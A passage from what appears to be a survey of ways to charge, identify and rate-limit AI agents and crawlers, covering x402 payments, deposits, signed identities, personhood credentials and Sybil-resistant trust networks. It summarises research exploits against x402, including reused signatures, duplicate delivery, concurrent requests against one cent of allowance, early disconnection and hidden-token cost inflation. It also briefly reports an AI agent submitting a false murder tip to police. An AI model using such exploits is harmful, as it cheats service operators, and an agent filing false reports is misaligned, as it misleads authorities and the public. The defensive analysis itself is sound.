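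Only about $188,000 can be shown to have reached a service in the main catalogue of sellers. At most $20.3 million could have been genuine trade. The catalogue's 25,163 listings for Base led to only 811 recipients, of whom 249 had ever earned at least $10.

In *Who's Actually Paying?*, Hodge (2026) of TRM Labs, a blockchain analysis company, tried to estimate how much of the money came from agents. Removing payments that didn't look like commerce left $25.6 million across three blockchains over about 16 months. He attributed 0.6 to 7.5 percent of that, or $150,000 to $1.9 million, to agents. The estimate may be too low, because he counted any payer that always pays the same price as an ordinary script, and agents that do only one job may also pay the same price every time.

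### Charging crawlers

Cloudflare's Monetization Gateway lets its customers charge for web pages, data and other services through x402. Cloudflare's servers request and check the payments, so the customer's server doesn't have to. The gateway was in closed beta at the start of October, according to *Cloudflare Moves Monetization Gateway & Pay Per Use Into Beta* (Southern, 2026).

A second system charges for the use of content instead of for each visit. Cloudflare's *Pay Per Use* (2026) explains that AI companies report when they use a publisher's work, and Cloudflare bills them and pays the publisher. The system charges only companies that report their use. Constantin's *Cloudflare gives AI crawlers a September deadline to pay up* (2026) reports that Cloudflare also announced it would block AI training bots by default from pages with advertising, starting on 15 September. The block gives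 companies a reason to pay if Cloudflare can recognise their bots.

Most publishers want people to keep reading for free, so they have to tell people from agents in order to charge only agents. A scraper that passes for a person pays nothing. A service that charges every caller doesn't need to tell them apart.

### Work that nobody pays for

Ling and colleagues, in their security analysis of May 2026, found several ways to get a service through x402 without paying properly.

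The agent's signature covers the recipient, the amount and an expiry time, but not what the agent is buying. In 100 trials on a test server, a signature for one item always worked for another item at the same price. The seller still received the right amount, but a buyer could use a payment for an open page to get into a restricted one.

A server that delivers before the payment is final can also deliver twice for one payment. In each of 50 rounds, the researchers sent 20 copies of one signed request at the same moment. Their test server delivered twice but received only one payment in 6 percent of the rounds.

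The largest losses affected services that charge by the token, because the price isn't known until the model has finished. The buyer authorises a maximum, the service sends the answer as the model writes it, and the facilitator collects the money afterwards. The researchers gave one wallet an allowance of one cent and sent 50 requests at once. The service checked every request against the same unspent cent and produced answers worth 4.7 cents in total. It collected payment for only four answers, about a tenth of a cent altogether.

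In another test, the facilitator's default settings allowed ten collections a second. A burst of 50 requests got 50 answers but led to only five payments. Buyers could also avoid payment by disconnecting after 500 tokens, before the service requested it, and this worked in every trial.

Reasoning models cause a further problem because they write tokens that the buyer never sees. Suppose an answer of 100 visible tokens can take anywhere from 0 to 800 hidden ones, and each token costs the service one unit. The answer then costs the service between 100 and 900 units, but a service that sets its price by the visible answer has to charge the same price P every time. A buyer whose answer needed no hidden tokens pays P/100 times what it cost, while an answer that needed 800 costs the service 900/P times what the buyer pays. The product of these two factors is 9 at any price, so the larger one is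 always at least 3. If there can be up to Θ hidden tokens for each visible one, the larger factor is at least √(1 + Θ).

A reasoning gate is meant to make an attacker's model use tokens, but here the attacker makes the service's model use them. Ling and colleagues project that attackers could raise costs by a factor of 35 to 3,213 on ten commercial models, a projection that relies partly on published estimates of hidden tokens.

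A service can avoid most of these losses by holding back its answer until the payment is final. It can also have the buyer put the maximum price into escrow, an account that neither side controls, and refund whatever the buyer doesn't use. The researchers built a version that limits the length of each session, includes hidden tokens in the price, and collects payment every thousand tokens. None of 500 attempted attacks succeeded against it, and it added 28 milliseconds to a typical request. To prevent one item from being swapped for another, x402 itself would have to change so that the signature covers the whole request.

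### Why a deposit costs honest users little

An agent's operator pays a deposit and gets it back unless someone proves abuse. Suppose the deposit is D, an abuser loses it with probability q, and an honest user loses it by mistake with probability f. The abuser then expects to lose qD and the honest user fD, and both lose interest on the money while it is held. A puzzle requires the same work from both, but a deposit costs the abuser more on average if q is greater than f.

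The seller of fake accounts was assumed to make five cents on each, and stopping that seller took a 69-minute puzzle. A ten-cent deposit is enough if the website detects half of all fake accounts within 30 days and keeps their deposits. An honest person loses about 0.08 cents in interest over those 30 days, at 10 percent a year. If the website wrongly keeps one deposit in a hundred, honest people lose another 0.1 cents each on average.

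Closing a fake account costs the seller little if the buyer has already paid for it, and the seller can open another one. If the website also keeps a deposit, the seller loses money each time, even if the website takes a month to notice that the account is fake.

Deposits become less practical when a single abuse is worth a lot. *AgentCity* (2026) gives an example in which cheating on one task could gain $100,000, the effective detection probability is 80.5 percent, and the penalty is 33 percent of the deposit. For the expected penalty to match the gain, the deposit has to be about $376,000 (0.805 × 0.33 × $376,000 ≈ $100,000). Locking up even $324,000 costs an honest operator about $89 a day in lost returns, so only institutions and others with cheap capital could take part. Small operators could pool their money, but they would share the losses when one of them cheated.

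*Tempting the Agent* (2026) suggests that very large deposits could backfire. If tying up the money costs more than an agent earns from honest work, staying honest becomes less attractive. The paper's main model assumes this doesn't happen, and the paper leaves the case for later research.

*A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (2026) proposes a network in which people earn money by running AI models on their own computers. Workers don't need capital for a deposit because the network holds back their earnings instead, and each payment becomes final only after W days. A worker who earns r per job and does λ jobs a day therefore has about rλW at stake. At one cent a job, 1,000 jobs a day and a wait of seven days, that is $70.

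The network checks new workers often and established ones less often. A worker with $7 at stake who is checked one time in ten risks as much per dishonest job as a worker with $70 at stake who is checked one time in a hundred. A cheat who returns under a new name starts again with nothing at stake and frequent checks. This works for agents that earn money, but a scraper earns nothing from the websites it visits, so the websites have no earnings to withhold.

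### Who decides what counts as abuse?

*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) proposes limiting the judge's task to promises that a program can check. For example, the provider of an email assistant promises that it will write only to people on a certain list, and deposits money to back the promise. The assistant's actions go into a record. A user who thinks it broke the promise files a complaint with a smaller deposit, meant to discourage false claims. A verifier compares the record with the promise, and if the complaint is right, the user receives money from the provider's deposit.

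A deposit has an advantage over a puzzle because the injured user gets the money. But the verifier has to see what the assistant did, which may include private messages. A verifier can check a promise to write only to certain people, but many harms, such as misleading someone, don't fit a checkable promise.

A judge also needs to learn of the abuse before the deposit is returned. The Philadelphia police learned the source of the false murder tip 81 days after Claude submitted it. If the site had held a deposit for 30 days, Anthropic would have got it back 51 days before the police learned the source, unless the site had treated its own spam label as proof and kept the money.

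Deposits can be computing resources instead of money. Baxi (2026), in *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy*, suggests agents deposit GPU-hours or AI model credits. An agent would lose its deposit if it broke a contract or if a test showed it had become less reliable. The tests would check, among other things, whether the agent keeps to its instructions and resists invented information. At least three different AI models would score the results.

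Baxi gives the proposal one short paragraph and leaves the details for later. A deposit would waste less computing than a puzzle, because honest agents get it back. But unused processor time can't be stored, so a deposit of GPU-hours would have to be a claim on some provider's computing time, which is much like money. An attacker could also deposit credits from a stolen AI account.

### Showing who is responsible

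An agent's operator can publish a public key and sign every request with the matching private key, much as a mail server signs a message under DKIM. The website can look up the key to identify the operator. The site's owner can then limit the operator, block it or complain to it. As with email, signing takes very little computation.

Signed identities would help most with a misaligned agent whose operator wants to behave well. If the false tip had carried Anthropic's signature, the police could have contacted the company the same day. But a criminal would leave requests unsigned and pretend to be a person. To stop criminals this way, a website has to treat all unsigned requests with more suspicion, including those from real people.

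Signing also reduces privacy somewhat. If one person runs an agent under one key, every website can recognise that person's agent, and websites can compare their records of it.

A personhood credential is meant to show that a person stands behind an agent without naming them. A typical design works like this:

1. An issuer, perhaps a government office, checks that the applicant is a real person who doesn't already have a credential, and then signs one.
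2. When the person's agent visits a website, it proves that it has a signed credential without showing which one. Cryptographers call this a zero-knowledge proof.
3. The agent also computes a pseudonym from the credential and the website's name. The pseudonym stays the same at that website, but two websites can't match theirs.
4. The website counts everything that arrives under the pseudonym towards one limit, however many agents the person runs.

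How well verified identities limit agents depends on the issuer. Criminals who bribe or hack it can get credentials for as many invented people as they like, while a real person without the right documents may not get one. People can also rent out their credentials. If one rents for $5 a month and a website allows each person 1,000 requests a day, a scraper would pay about $167 per million requests. That is far more than Anubis puzzles cost, but little for a fraudster who expects to make $2 from each message.

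### Many identities, one attacker

Limits per account have the same weakness if accounts are cheap to open. An attacker who wants a thousand times the limit can open a thousand accounts, which security researchers call a Sybil attack.

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports that people had registered more than 550,000 agent identities in blockchain-based markets by October 2026. Agents in these markets may choose sellers by their reviews, but the paper cites a study that linked 59 to 91 percent of reviewers on three blockchains to apparently coordinated campaigns. Pushing a typical seller's score above 90 out of 100 cost between 0.3 and 5.5 cents.

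AgentValve, a prototype, limits what fake sellers can take by tracking how much money each agent trusts another with. An agent can pay a seller only if a chain of trust connects them and every link has enough unused trust to cover the payment. Suppose two honest agents each trust a fraudster with $10. The fraudster can create 10,000 more identities that vouch for each other, but every payment from an honest agent to any of them must pass through one of those two links. The honest agents can therefore lose at most $20 in total at any one time.

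An unresolved payment reduces the trust available along the chain. If the buyer is satisfied, that trust is restored, and the buyer directly trusts the seller with an additional amount equal to the payment. If the buyer complains, the trust is permanently lost. If the buyer doesn't respond before a deadline, the links return to what they were before the payment.

Zhang and colleagues tested the prototype with up to 10,000 fake identities. Under a simple count of good reviews, the amount at risk grew 10,000-fold, but under AgentValve it stayed the same. This result follows from the design, so the test mostly confirms that the software works as intended.

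Approving a common payment costs 4 to 21 cents, which is too much for a one-cent request. On a network built from real Ethereum transactions, at most half of the attempted payments found a suitable chain, mainly because there was too little trust between agents. In large simulated networks with more connections, nearly all did.

AgentValve also needs some agents that everybody accepts as honest from the start. It limits losses at any one moment, not in total, so a fraudster can steal again if buyers don't notice a fraud before the deadline. Malicious buyers can also complain about good service to destroy trust between honest agents, though this costs them money.

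The prototype protects buyers from sellers, but the method could also protect websites from visitors. Zhang and colleagues mention an earlier system, Ostra, that used similar credit to limit unwanted messages.

### What puzzles still do better

A visitor can solve a puzzle without an account, money or documents, and the website doesn't have to trust any issuer. This matters most for Tor's onion services, which don't learn who their visitors are. A source who wants to send documents to a journalist shouldn't have to leave a payment in a permanent public ledger. Even though the ledger doesn't contain names, researchers can group wallets by who funded them, and an exchange may know who owns one of them.

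A website that uses puzzles also doesn't depend on outside companies to let its visitors in. Ling and colleagues found in their security analysis that one operator handled the payments for 74 percent of active x402 sellers on Base. A fault at that operator could cut off most of those sellers' customers.

Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, point out that people can open cryptocurrency accounts without registering or identifying themselves. In that respect, cryptocurrency payments resemble puzzles more than card payments do, though the user still has to obtain the money. They also argue that supporters have yet to show, with numbers, that cryptocurrency serves agents better than ordinary payment systems.

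### Combinations, and stolen accounts

Companies are starting to combine payment with identity. In August, Cloudflare announced wallets for agents with an optional identity (Manic, 2026, *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access*). Its chief executive has also suggested that websites may charge agents less if they explain why they are visiting (Southern, 2026, *Cloudflare CEO Likens AI Agent Optimization To A New Version Of SEO*). A discount would give honest operators a reason to provide this information, but a dishonest agent could invent an explanation, so the website would need a way to check it.

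Payment alone doesn't show who is responsible for an agent. Hodge notes that owners can claim their agents in public registries, but that nobody verifies these claims and most owners don't make them.

Stolen wallets and cards weaken any charge in money, much as botnets weaken puzzles. A stolen wallet does eventually run out, since $50 pays for 5,000 requests at one cent each, while a hijacked laptop can keep solving puzzles until its owner notices. But the victim loses more when money is stolen than when a laptop is hijacked. Nobody can reverse an x402 payment once it is final, so the wallet's owner loses the money unless the recipient agrees to return it. With a stolen card, the bank may take the money back from the website, which has then served the thief for free.

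Combining payment with identity doesn't help if a thief takes over an account that has both. Stolen AI accounts already on sale come close to this, since the owner has passed the company's checks and still pays the bill. A deposit would also be the owner's money, so the website would penalise the victim for what the thief's agent did. A limit per account would stop the agent only when it exceeded the owner's allowance.
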